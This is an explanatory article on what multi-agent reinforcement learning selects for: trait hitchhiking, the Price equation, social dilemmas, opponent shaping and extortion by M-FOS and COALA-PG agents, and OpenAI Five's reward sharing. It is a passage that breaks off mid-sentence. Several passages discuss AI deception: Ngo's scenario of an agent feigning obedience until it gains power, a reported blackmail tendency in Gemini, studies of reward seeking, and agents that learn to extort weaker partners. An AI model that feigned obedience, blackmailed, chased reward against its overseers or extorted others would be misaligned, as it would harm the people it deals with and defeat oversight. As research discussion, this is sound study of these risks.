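# What multi-agent training selects for beyond the cooperation it intends

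## How training among other agents selects behaviour

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers have used it to build strong players of board games and video games, to study how groups manage common resources, and more recently to train language models that split a job among themselves. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward with the particular co-players present, where a co-player is any other agent in the environment, partner or opponent. The cooperation that developers often hope for is only one of the behaviours that can earn reward.

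A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. Training runs in episodes, such as one game of Go or one attempt at a coding problem. During an episode the agent collects reward, a number whose definition the designer fixes in advance. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. When a single agent trains in a fixed environment, the best policy stays the same. With several agents, the reward that agent 1 can expect depends on everyone's policy, $J_1(\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_n)$, so the best policy for agent 1 may change whenever agent 2's policy does.

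*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) uses a one-player version of Go to show what an opponent adds. A lone player trying to surround as much territory as possible puts stones along the edge and then has nothing left to learn. With an opponent, the game is deep enough to study for a lifetime. In machine learning, a curriculum is a planned sequence of tasks, and "autocurriculum" is the paper's term for a sequence of challenges that learners create for one another.

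In self-play, an agent trains against or alongside copies of itself, so it always meets a co-player of about its own strength. Self-play produced superhuman programs for backgammon, Go and chess (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025, *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*), and training in competing teams produced agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. In the hide-and-seek game of *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), hiders and seekers went through several phases of an arms race, each requiring more elaborate teamwork and use of objects than the one before.

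Progress of this sort can also lead back to earlier strategies. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, every strategy loses to some other, and an old strategy can return once a learner forgets how to beat it. Developers therefore tend to keep many varied older policies as opponents. Population-based training goes further by training many agents in parallel, copying the better performers and varying their settings. In a variant that Leibo and colleagues describe, the number of agents of each kind grows with that kind's success. A successful policy then meets more and more of its own kind, so each round of selection changes the mix of agents that policies face in the next.

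### What an update strengthens

Most of this training uses policy gradient methods, which shift a network's parameters towards actions that preceded above-average reward. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a version common in language-model training, the model attempts one task several times. The algorithm calculates each attempt's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from that attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and receive a reward of 1, while six fail and receive 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that task.

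Among other agents the average moves. An action that beat it with clumsy partners may fall below it once the partners improve.

The update also acts on whole attempts, so anything else the successful ones had in common becomes more likely too, whether or not it helped. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) compares this with Dmitry Belyaev's foxes. Belyaev bred them for tameness alone, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

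Copying in a population works by the same logic, and an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection makes it exact. Let $z$ be the amount of some trait in a policy, $\bar z$ its average over the population, and $w$ the policy's relative fitness: the number of copies it leaves, divided by the population's average. Then

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

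The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive when policies with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term, transmission, covers any difference $\Delta z$ between a policy and its copies.

In a simple example, four policies gather food, and each makes up a quarter of the population. The trait is the share of encounters in which a policy gives food to an outsider. Each policy is rewarded only for the food it keeps, and it leaves copies in proportion to that reward.

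| Policy | Gives to outsiders, $z$ | Reward | Relative fitness, $w$ | $w \times z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 14 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.3 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.5 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.9 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.45 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.36 |

The covariance is the average of $w \times z$ minus the product of the two averages, which is 0.36 − (1.0 × 0.45) = −0.09. If the copies are exact, generosity to outsiders falls from 0.45 to 0.36 in one round, although nothing in the reward refers to outsiders. If each copy's generosity is instead 0.05 higher than its parent's, transmission adds 0.05, so the total change is −0.04 and the new average is 0.41.

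Selection and copying errors can push in opposite directions. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) defines selection as the change that comes from shifts in how common each variant is, and transmission as all other change, which includes copying errors. Transmission can be large enough to matter even for fitness. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) proves that average fitness is certain to rise only when mutation rates are very low.

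*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) shows that the same theory can describe a population of agents and a single network under gradient updates. As the variants in a population cluster more closely around their average, the statistical slopes in Price's equation become the gradients of ordinary machine learning. Soubki and colleagues reach the same conclusion differently. They treat each pairing of a prompt with a possible answer as a member of a population, and let $w$ be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before.

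The equation, though, is an accounting identity that holds for any change. It divides up a change that has already happened but can't predict the next one, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious limit in multi-agent settings, because the covariance depends on which other agents are present. If the outsiders in the example began to return food to those who had fed them, policy D might do best.

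### One score, several dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way that persists when the partners, rewards or setting change. A training score is weak evidence of an agent's disposition. For example, an agent might train only with copies of itself, in a group where everyone helps and can return favours, and learn to help reliably and score well. At least four rules would produce that record, and they would lead to different behaviour as soon as the situation changed.

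| Rule | Training: a copy that can repay, in a group that helps | A stranger that can repay, in a group that helps | A copy that cannot repay, in a group that helps | A stranger that can repay, in a group that shuns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help anyone | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Help copies of myself | Helps | Refuses | Helps | Refuses |
| Help whoever can repay me | Helps | Helps | Refuses | Helps |
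| Follow the group | Helps | Helps | Helps | Refuses |

More training of the same kind will not separate policies that act alike in every training situation. They all receive the same reward, so $w$ is 1 for all of them and the covariance between fitness and whatever distinguishes them is zero. Which rule the agent ends up with then depends on where the network started, which rule it represents most easily, and chance. Tests with unfamiliar partners can reveal the difference.

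In the inclusive-fitness experiment of Rosseau and colleagues, agents learned to cooperate with some partners and not others. Each of 64 agents had a different "genotype" of six two-valued genes. They played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. Each agent's reward was its own payoff plus the partner's payoff times the share of genes they had in common. The agents learned to cooperate with a partner only when that share exceeded the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit. If the cost was half the benefit, for example, they cooperated only with partners who shared more than half their genes. An observer who saw these agents play only with close relatives would have seen steady cooperation and might well have concluded that they were cooperative in general. The designers wrote kinship into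 the reward, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary training produces favouritism, but it does show that observing agents with only some partners can hide favouritism completely.

Soubki and colleagues demonstrated this directly in a language model, with a user's hints in place of partners. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 updates, they tested every model on 512 questions with only wrong suggestions. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Working out the answer and following the suggestion had both earned reward during training, and these models learned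 the easier of the two. Models whose hints had been right 10% or 25% of the time were hardly swayed, which makes sense because random guessing would be right 25% of the time. A larger model that could do the arithmetic easily might have learned something else, so the size of the effect probably won't carry over. A faulty reward can't explain the result, because the reward measured correctness accurately throughout.

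How far good behaviour spreads from trained situations to untrained ones therefore depends on which dispositions the learner could have. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) formally models an agent that does as it learned in the situations training covered and follows its own bias everywhere else. Training shifts this bias, but the agent's starting bias limits the shift. Well-chosen training situations improve conduct elsewhere if the trainer can narrow down the possible biases in advance, but not if any bias is possible.

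So assumptions about which dispositions are likely matter a good deal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how reinforcement learning shapes what AI systems pursue, treats them much like prior probabilities in statistics. Systems with quite different motivations can earn top reward. A system might seek reward for its own sake, earn it as a means to some distant goal, or run on a patchwork of narrow habits. Which of these results then depends on simplicity, speed of reasoning and the model's earlier training.

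### Ngo's argument about core motivations

If some dispositions are useful in almost every environment, training among other agents should push towards them whatever the task. Richard Ngo made this argument in *Multi-agent safety* (2020) about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with humanlike general cognitive skills.

Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argues that agents need a long series of suitable challenges to develop general skills. People would find that series very hard to design, but an autocurriculum in a rich simulated world might supply it. The reward could be something trivial, such as virtual food. To get more of it, agents might work out theories of their simulated physics, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions. Most of their interesting behaviour would then come from the pressures of dealing with one another, and the designer's choice of reward would have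 little influence on it. A habit that helps in one setting and hurts in the next is strengthened and then weakened. But Ngo expects gathering resources and building coalitions to help in almost every situation, so they go on being reinforced and may become core motivations, which the agent pursues for their own sake.

The conclusion resembles the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of convergent instrumental goals, which holds that agents with very different final goals all have reason to acquire resources as a means to those goals. Ngo distinguishes the two because Bostrom's thesis is about agents that already have goals, while Ngo's argument is about the process that gives agents their goals.

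The argument assumes that AGI emerges from a long period of training among other agents, that the later training on real jobs is short by comparison, and that the agents' motivations are stable enough to carry over from one period to the other. In 2020, the language model GPT-3 seemed to Ngo the closest existing match to this pattern, but he was not sure it was useful to speak of it as having motivations.

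The main doubt is whether such goals would survive later training. Ngo gives the example of an agent that has learned to amass resources and is then fine-tuned to run a company, where developers don't want it to hoard. The agent could lose the old goal, or it could infer that the best way to amass resources in the long run is to pretend to obey until it has more power. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely because it takes one extra inference, whereas the first requires removing a goal that very long training had reinforced. The argument depends on how late in training the new task arrives. A commenter objected that agents might also treat obedience to human instructions, the motivation Ngo hoped to train in earlier, as only a means to other goals. Ngo conceded the worry but contrasted a task that arrives 99% of the way through training with one that arrives 20% of the way through.

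*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* raises the possibility that an agent that only ever earns reward in training could lose the machinery for doing anything else. But it also notes that current language models keep much of the character of their initial training even after reinforcement learning, partly because they never try many of the behaviours that would have been rewarded. Later training can also add unwanted traits. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that filtering bad examples out of a model's fine-tuning data often fails to prevent this. Google's Gemini had picked up two such traits, confusion about dates and a readiness to blackmail in a contrived test, largely from the "teacher" model that wrote its fine-tuning examples. For certain small sets of prompts, dropping the examples did not remove the traits,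 but having another model write the examples did. The arithmetic experiment also shows that 100 updates can change a small model's behaviour a great deal.

These findings are compatible if a behaviour's survival depends on what the later training contains. If a hoarding agent acts like a good chief executive in every situation the developers set up, it gets the same reward as a loyal agent, and training doesn't select against hoarding. Training does select against it if the developers include situations where the two agents would act differently and reward the loyal action. The length of the later training would then matter less than Ngo's account suggests, and its variety would matter more.

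Varied training may also select for reward-seeking. In *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model of reinforcement learning, more diverse training tasks favour reasoning about reward itself over task-specific habits, even when such reasoning starts out rare. This is close to Ngo's mechanism, with reward-seeking in place of the pursuit of resources and coalitions. Tests on real models disagree so far. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of one model what its grader liked and what another authority, such as its users, liked. Versions with more reinforcement learning sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Neither study trained agents together, so both bear on Ngo's argument only by analogy. Much of the debate is still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of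 RL Dynamics* (2026) responds to this problem with a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common.

So far, language models have developed in a different order from the one Ngo imagined, learning first from an enormous body of human text and training with other agents only later. Developers have practical reasons for adding this training, most of which appear in Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). Several copies of a model can try different approaches to a hard problem at once, finish separate parts sooner, and each keep less in working memory than a single copy would need to. Anthropic's multi-agent research tool beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test and cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%. It also used 3.75 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes), so some of that gain reflects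 more computation, and the expense may not be worth it for cheap consumer products. At the time, engineers assigned the copies their roles through elaborate written prompts. Epoch AI expected training to replace those prompts, since an agent in the middle of a task has better information than its designer about how many helpers it needs and how to divide the work. These teams worked for a single user or company, but Epoch AI foresaw agents from rival laboratories, with competing interests, eventually dealing with one another.

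## Conflicting payoffs: defection, reciprocity and extortion

The most basic pressure on agents that train together comes from the payoffs of the game itself. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so. When two players can each cooperate or defect, four payoffs describe the game. Both get the reward $R$ if both cooperate, and the punishment $P$ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff $T$ and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff $S$. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call the game a social dilemma when

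$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S, \qquad \text{and either } T > R \text{ or } P > S$$

The third condition means that steady cooperation yields a higher payoff than taking turns exploiting each other. The last condition covers two motives for defecting: greed ($T > R$), where a player gets more by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating too, and fear ($P > S$), where a player gets more from mutual defection than from being the only cooperator.

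| Game | $R$ | $S$ | $T$ | $P$ | Greed, $T - R$ | Fear, $P - S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two motives affect a learner differently. In Stag Hunt, defection stops paying once the partner cooperates reliably, so good partners may be enough to train good behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, a reliably cooperative partner is still worth exploiting. (Two sellers who could undercut each other face the same payoffs, except that their customers pay for any cooperation.)

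Outside textbook games, cooperation is usually a pattern of behaviour over hundreds of steps, which an agent has to learn to carry out. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies rather than single actions. They measure some behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and set one threshold for cooperative policies and another for defecting ones. Then they play the two kinds against each other and average the long-run rewards to estimate $R$, $S$, $T$ and $P$. If those estimates meet the conditions above, the game is a "sequential social dilemma".

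### Gathering, Wolfpack and the commons

Leibo and colleagues built two such games on a small grid. In Gathering, two players collect apples worth one point each, and each apple grows back after a set time. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. The shooter gets no points for this, so the only reason to shoot is to have the apples to oneself. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there.

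After 40 million steps of training, agents in Gathering fired at each other often if apples were scarce or if a hit removed the rival for a long time. Where apples were plentiful, they mostly left each other alone. Leibo and colleagues then matched the peaceful policies against the aggressive ones, and most of the pairings that produced a social dilemma produced a prisoner's dilemma. Greed favors aggression because removing a peaceful rival leaves more apples for the aggressor. Fear favors it too, because two aggressive players take turns removing each other and each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one gets none. In Wolfpack, a larger team reward or a wider capture distance led to more joint hunting. Some pairs met before hunting together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

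Larger neural networks defected more in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to larger networks using their extra capacity to learn the harder behaviour in each game. In Gathering the harder behaviour is defection, because hitting a moving rival takes skill, while picking apples hardly depends on what the other player does. In Wolfpack it is cooperation, because coordinating with a partner is harder than hunting alone. Both games can reduce to the same prisoner's dilemma, so a payoff table can't show this difference.

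Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. This result is less expected, because in the theory of repeated games, players who care about the future can sustain cooperation to avoid losing goodwill later. In Gathering, the likely reason is that shooting a rival brings a reward only later, when the apples are free. These agents also acted only on their current view, so they could not reward or punish what another agent had done earlier in the episode.

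In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), also at DeepMind, put twelve agents in a shared orchard where apples regrew faster when more were left nearby. An empty spot had a 10% chance per step of growing an apple if more than four apples remained close by, a 1% chance if only one or two did, and no chance if none did, so a patch that the agents had stripped stayed bare until the episode ended. The agents could also use a beam to remove one another for 25 steps.

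Training went through three phases. For about 900 episodes the agents learned to find apples and to stop using the beam, which did not yet benefit them. Then they harvested so well that they stripped the orchard halfway through each episode. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random at the start. From about episode 1,500 they learned that removing a rival with the beam left more apples for themselves. Fighting spread, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level because several agents were out of play at any moment, which gave the apples time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents used the orchard much less sustainably.

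The group solved its resource problem by fighting. If only one agent had the beam, it held a small territory, kept the others out and harvested there sustainably, while the rest generally exhausted the remainder of the map. When every agent had a beam and walls made some regions easy to defend, rewards became more unequal. On a map where one region was richer than the others, the first agent to learn to exclude its rivals kept its advantage. Perolat and colleagues also compared what each agent would gain from a policy that used the beam and one that did not. After 3,000 episodes, using the beam earned an agent more reward whatever the others did, although the group as a whole did best when seven of the players did not use it.

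These experiments are old and used tiny networks, with 32 units per layer by default, so the effect of network size is weak evidence about today's models. The distinction between payoffs and difficulty of learning has held up better, as have Perolat and colleagues' measures of sustainability, equality and peace. An agent's own reward can fall while its skill grows, so the reward curve alone would not have shown most of what happened in the orchard. Both studies used "naive learners", agents that each treated the others as a fixed part of the environment even though the others were learning too. Later research mostly turned to this limitation.

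### Shaping a partner that learns

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, naive learners nearly always end up defecting. One remedy is to add other players' payoffs to each agent's reward, but this requires control over all the rewards. Opponent shaping instead leaves the rewards selfish and has an agent choose its actions to influence what another agent learns.

The method that started this line of research is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, tested on a version of the game with $R = -1$, $S = -3$, $T = 0$ and $P = -2$. A simple policy for this game needs only five numbers: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the two agents' parameters, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected long-run rewards. A naive learner changes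 $\theta_1$ in whatever direction raises $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. A LOLA agent first estimates the step its opponent is about to take, $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$, where $\eta$ is the size of the opponent's step. It then tries to raise its own reward as it will be after that step:

$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2) \approx V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$$

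Since $\Delta\theta_2$ depends on $\theta_1$, the update for agent 1 gains an extra term, proportional to

$$(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

The first factor measures which changes in the opponent would benefit agent 1. The second measures how agent 1's policy alters the direction in which the opponent learns. If agent 1 always defects, the opponent learns that cooperating gains it nothing. If agent 1 instead cooperates only after the opponent has done so, the opponent's next update moves it towards cooperation, which benefits agent 1. The extra term therefore favours conditional cooperation, even though it counts only agent 1's payoff.

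Two LOLA agents learned to play in line with tit-for-tat about 81% of the time, compared with 21% for two naive learners. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The LOLA pair's average reward per round was −1.06, close to the −1 of full cooperation, while the naive pair's was −1.98. The LOLA pair's reward fell to −1.17 when the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games. In a harder game on a grid, where picking up a coin of the other player's colour takes two points from that player, LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time, or about 60% if they had to infer the opponent's parameters from its behaviour. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

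This reciprocity depends on each LOLA agent assuming that the other is naive, which is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022), a paper on making the method consistent, calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent assumes that it can shape the other without adapting in turn. This does little harm in the prisoner's dilemma but a lot in the version of Chicken used in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), where a collision loses 100 points. LOLA agents tended to head straight on to teach the other player to swerve, which worked against most learners, but they averaged −85.96 against each other.

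Lu and colleagues' own method, M-FOS, needs no model of how the opponent learns. It treats a whole training run as one long game. In each move, it chooses a policy for the next episode, after which the opponent updates. M-FOS learns to maximise its total reward over 100 of these updates. LOLA looks one update ahead, so the longer horizon makes a big difference against a naive learner.

| Pairing in the repeated prisoner's dilemma | First player's average reward | Second player's average reward |
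|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

LOLA earned more than the naive learner it played against, but the naive learner still did better than it would have against another naive learner. Against M-FOS, the naive learner did worse than if both had always defected. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until its opponent became cooperative, then alternated between an extortionate policy and plain defection. The naive learner's updates were always too small to keep up with these changes.

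M-FOS also beat LOLA, −0.73 to −2.09, although Foerster and colleagues had found no gain from exploiting LOLA with higher-order versions of itself. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with both a genetic algorithm and an ordinary policy gradient method, and reported the better score for each opponent. Only the version trained with the genetic algorithm exploited LOLA. The other version roughly tied with it, at −1.03 to −1.02.

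### Extortion in numbers

To test whether M-FOS could exploit only slow learners, Lu and colleagues trained it against an opponent that saw M-FOS's next policy and calculated a near-perfect response. M-FOS still came out ahead, averaging −0.71, and the two players' scores lay almost on a straight line. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson had described strategies that produce such a line, after mathematicians had studied the game for decades without noticing them. M-FOS's rediscovery of these strategies surprised the researchers, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

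Press and Dyson called these strategies "zero-determinant", after the matrix algebra in their proof. An extortionate one guarantees that whatever player Y does, player X's surplus over the punishment payoff is a fixed multiple $\chi$ (chi) of Y's surplus:

$$s_X - P = \chi\,(s_Y - P)$$

Here $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the long-run average scores. *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) gives an example with $\chi = 3$ for the payoffs $T = 5$, $R = 3$, $P = 1$ and $S = 0$. X's chance of cooperating depends only on the previous round. It equals X's surplus in that round minus three times Y's surplus, all divided by 26, plus 1 if X cooperated in that round.

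| Previous round | X's surplus | Y's surplus | X's surplus minus 3 × Y's | X's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The guarantee holds because the number of times X switches from cooperating to defecting can differ by at most one from the number of times it switches back. Over a long game, the changes in X's chance of cooperating must therefore average out to zero. Each change is proportional to X's surplus minus three times Y's, so that difference must also average zero, however Y plays.

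If Y always defects, X soon stops cooperating too, and both average 1. If Y cooperates at random half the time, X averages 2.56 and Y 1.52. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, and the averages are 3.73 for X and 1.91 for Y. Each step towards cooperation raises Y's own score, so a learner that follows its reward will end up always cooperating. X then earns more than the 3 points each player would get from mutual cooperation, and Y earns less.

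People also give in to extortion. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human volunteers played against computer programs. Extortionate programs did better than generous ones when the game was long enough and the volunteers knew they were facing a machine. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given.

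Extortion does badly against itself, however. If X and Y both insist on three times the other's surplus, they can both get their way only if each scores 1. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) proves that no Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, includes an extortionate strategy. In the example, Y's best response is to cooperate every round, but X could then earn 5 by always defecting. In evolving populations, zero-determinant strategies therefore tend to give way to less coercive ones. But *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) shows that zero-determinant players can persist if they recognise one another, because they can then exploit everyone else without exploiting one another.

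### More than two players

An extortioner has less control over a large group than over a single opponent. In a two-player game, it can demand any multiple. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Public Goods Game* (2014) shows that in a public goods game, where players contribute to a pot that is multiplied and shared equally, the group's size and the pot's multiplier can limit the multiple an extortioner can demand, and that such a limit is more likely in larger groups.

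Learned shaping weakens in a similar way. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi et al., 2023) put a shaping agent among naive learners in four games with three to five players. With three players, the shaper exploited its co-players in every game, but total welfare was generally higher than among naive learners alone. The shaper's advantage shrank as players were added, especially in games that require a majority to cooperate.

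Adding more shapers did not reliably raise welfare. In the many-player prisoner's dilemma, welfare was highest when about a third of the group were shapers. Once shapers were a majority, they exploited the remaining naive learners so heavily that total welfare fell. In Snowdrift, where one person has to clear the road for everybody, more shapers did raise welfare, by coordinating on which naive learner would do the shovelling. A developer who looked only at total reward would count this as a success and miss that the shapers had left the work to a naive learner.

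### From extortion to cooperation

Two LOLA agents cooperate, and so do two M-FOS agents that trained first against naive partners and then gradually switched to each other. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains how a process that produces extortion can also produce this cooperation. It uses the payoffs from the LOLA experiments with 2 added to each, so mutual cooperation gives each agent a reward of 1 and mutual defection gives 0.

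A learning-aware agent can watch its partner learn over many episodes. When trained against naive learners, such an agent learned to extort them, even if it began as a pure defector. When two of these extortioners were then trained together, each still gained by making the other more cooperative, and neither kept giving in to extortion, so both moved towards full cooperation. A mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents also ended up cooperating, without separate training stages. But a group of only learning-aware agents never escaped mutual defection. None of them learned within the period they could observe, so their experience contained no sign that defecting now would affect how others played later.

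The explanation also accounts for a weakness in LOLA, which can produce either reciprocity or extortion depending on the number of look-ahead steps. With few steps, the imagined opponent stays close to the real one, which is itself a shaper, and the pair learns to cooperate. When Meulemans and colleagues increased the number of steps, the imagined opponent turned into an ordinary naive learner, and both agents' rewards fell. Each agent was trying to extort the other, rather than returning to unconditional defection, and a fresh naive learner trained against one of these policies gave in to the extortion.

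A learner usually updates on a batch of many games at once, so a single action in one game has only a tiny effect on what it learns. Meulemans and colleagues' algorithm, COALA-PG, adds up these effects across the batch so that the shaping signal doesn't vanish. When agents used the same recurrent network with M-FOS's update rule instead, the whole group ended up defecting, which suggests that the earlier cooperation between M-FOS agents relied on very simple policies and exact calculation of rewards.

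They also tested COALA-PG in CleanUp-lite, a two-player game derived from the orchard games. Apples grow faster when the river is clean, cleaning takes time away from picking, and either player can freeze the other with a zap. Agents trained only with naive partners got those partners to do most of the cleaning, though the partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods. When learning-aware agents trained in a mixed group and then played each other, they split the cleaning more fairly and zapped less. By 2024, then, selfish agents could reach a fairly peaceful arrangement in this kind of game, but they had to train with a particular mix of partners.

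*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removed most of the special machinery. Its agents were networks that read the whole history of a 100-round game and could adapt to a partner during play without any change to their weights. The partner was another learning agent in half the games and a fixed policy with five random probabilities in the rest, and the agents were not told which kind they faced. Both a standard actor-critic method and a new method that plans ahead with a learned model of the game produced cooperation between learning agents.

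Weis and colleagues studied the process in stages to find out why. Training against random fixed policies taught an agent to identify its opponent and switch to the best response within the game. They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, because it could steer a partner that adapted to its behaviour. When two extortioners trained together, they moved towards cooperation. With the standard method, however, some runs later collapsed into mutual defection.

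Removing the fixed policies from the group led to mutual defection, and so did telling the agents at the start whom they were playing. An agent that already knows its partner has less need to adapt during the game, so its partner has less adaptation to shape. Cooperation in this experiment therefore depended partly on anonymity. Many proposals for safe interaction between AI agents would give every agent a verifiable identity, which may still be a good idea for other reasons.

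### Cooperation or leverage

How these agents treat partners that can't push back is the best available evidence of what they learned, and most of it suggests they learned to use leverage. COALA-PG agents cooperated with their equals but extorted naive learners, lowering the learners' defection rate early in a run and exploiting that towards the end. Partway through training, Weis and colleagues' agents defected heavily once they had identified a fixed policy that did not reciprocate like tit-for-tat. M-FOS extorted or out-earned every other method it met in the prisoner's dilemma. Of the four rules in the previous section, this looks like helping whoever can repay, except that the agents also press partners that can't resist.

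LOLA is a partial exception, because its learning rule and its finished policy differ. An agent trained with the rule seeks an advantage over any learner, but two LOLA agents usually arrive at a policy close to tit-for-tat. A strict tit-for-tat player cooperates with anyone who cooperates and never outscores its partner. If a developer stopped training there and deployed the result, others could deal with it quite safely. The newer agents offer less reassurance because they adapt inside a fixed network, so they can still probe and pressure a partner after their weights are frozen.

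Leverage may be a good enough basis for cooperation among equals. Human cooperation also relies on the threat of retaliation, and naive partners often gained in absolute terms, as with LOLA and in CleanUp-lite. The argument is weaker where abilities differ widely. The clearest counterexample is M-FOS, whose naive partner ended up with less than it would have received from mutual defection.

Researchers began applying these methods to language models in 2025. Weis and colleagues group *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) with methods like LOLA, which estimate how a co-player's next update will respond. They group *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, by Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), with methods like M-FOS, which learn over many of the co-player's updates.

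The 2026 experiment may apply to language models even without such methods. Its networks were small, with 128 units of memory, and were trained only on the prisoner's dilemma. But its two main ingredients were the ability to adapt during an interaction, which language models already have, and a varied set of partners, which developers try to provide anyway. If the mechanism carries over, the choice of partner would matter a lot. Training a new model against a frozen older one is convenient and cheap, but it closely resembles the stage at which Weis and colleagues' agents learned to extort.

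## Shared reward: teamwork, free riding and self-sacrifice

A developer who controls every agent's reward has a more direct route to cooperation than opponent shaping, which is to pay each agent partly for what its teammates achieve. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, the team of five agents that beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the setting "team spirit", written $\tau$ (tau). If $\rho_i$ is the raw reward that agent $i$ earned and $\bar\rho$ is the average over the team, agent $i$ receives

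$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

At $\tau = 0$ each agent keeps only the reward it earned. At $\tau = 1$ all five agents receive the same amount, so an agent whose character dies loses only a fifth of the one-point penalty and shares in any reward the death made possible.

OpenAI ultimately wanted full reward sharing, a team spirit of $\tau = 1$, because only the team's success mattered, but started lower so that agents could first learn to fight competently. In short tests of early training, agents with no team spirit learned fastest at first, but those with 0.3 or 0.5 soon overtook them. A second full training run began at 0.3 and started increasing toward 0.8 after 13 days. It matched OpenAI Five's skill before the planned increase to 1, so the idea that full sharing works best late in training remained a hypothesis.

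### What a sacrifice has to earn

Separating an agent's own raw reward from its teammates' shows what the formula encourages. In a team of $n$,

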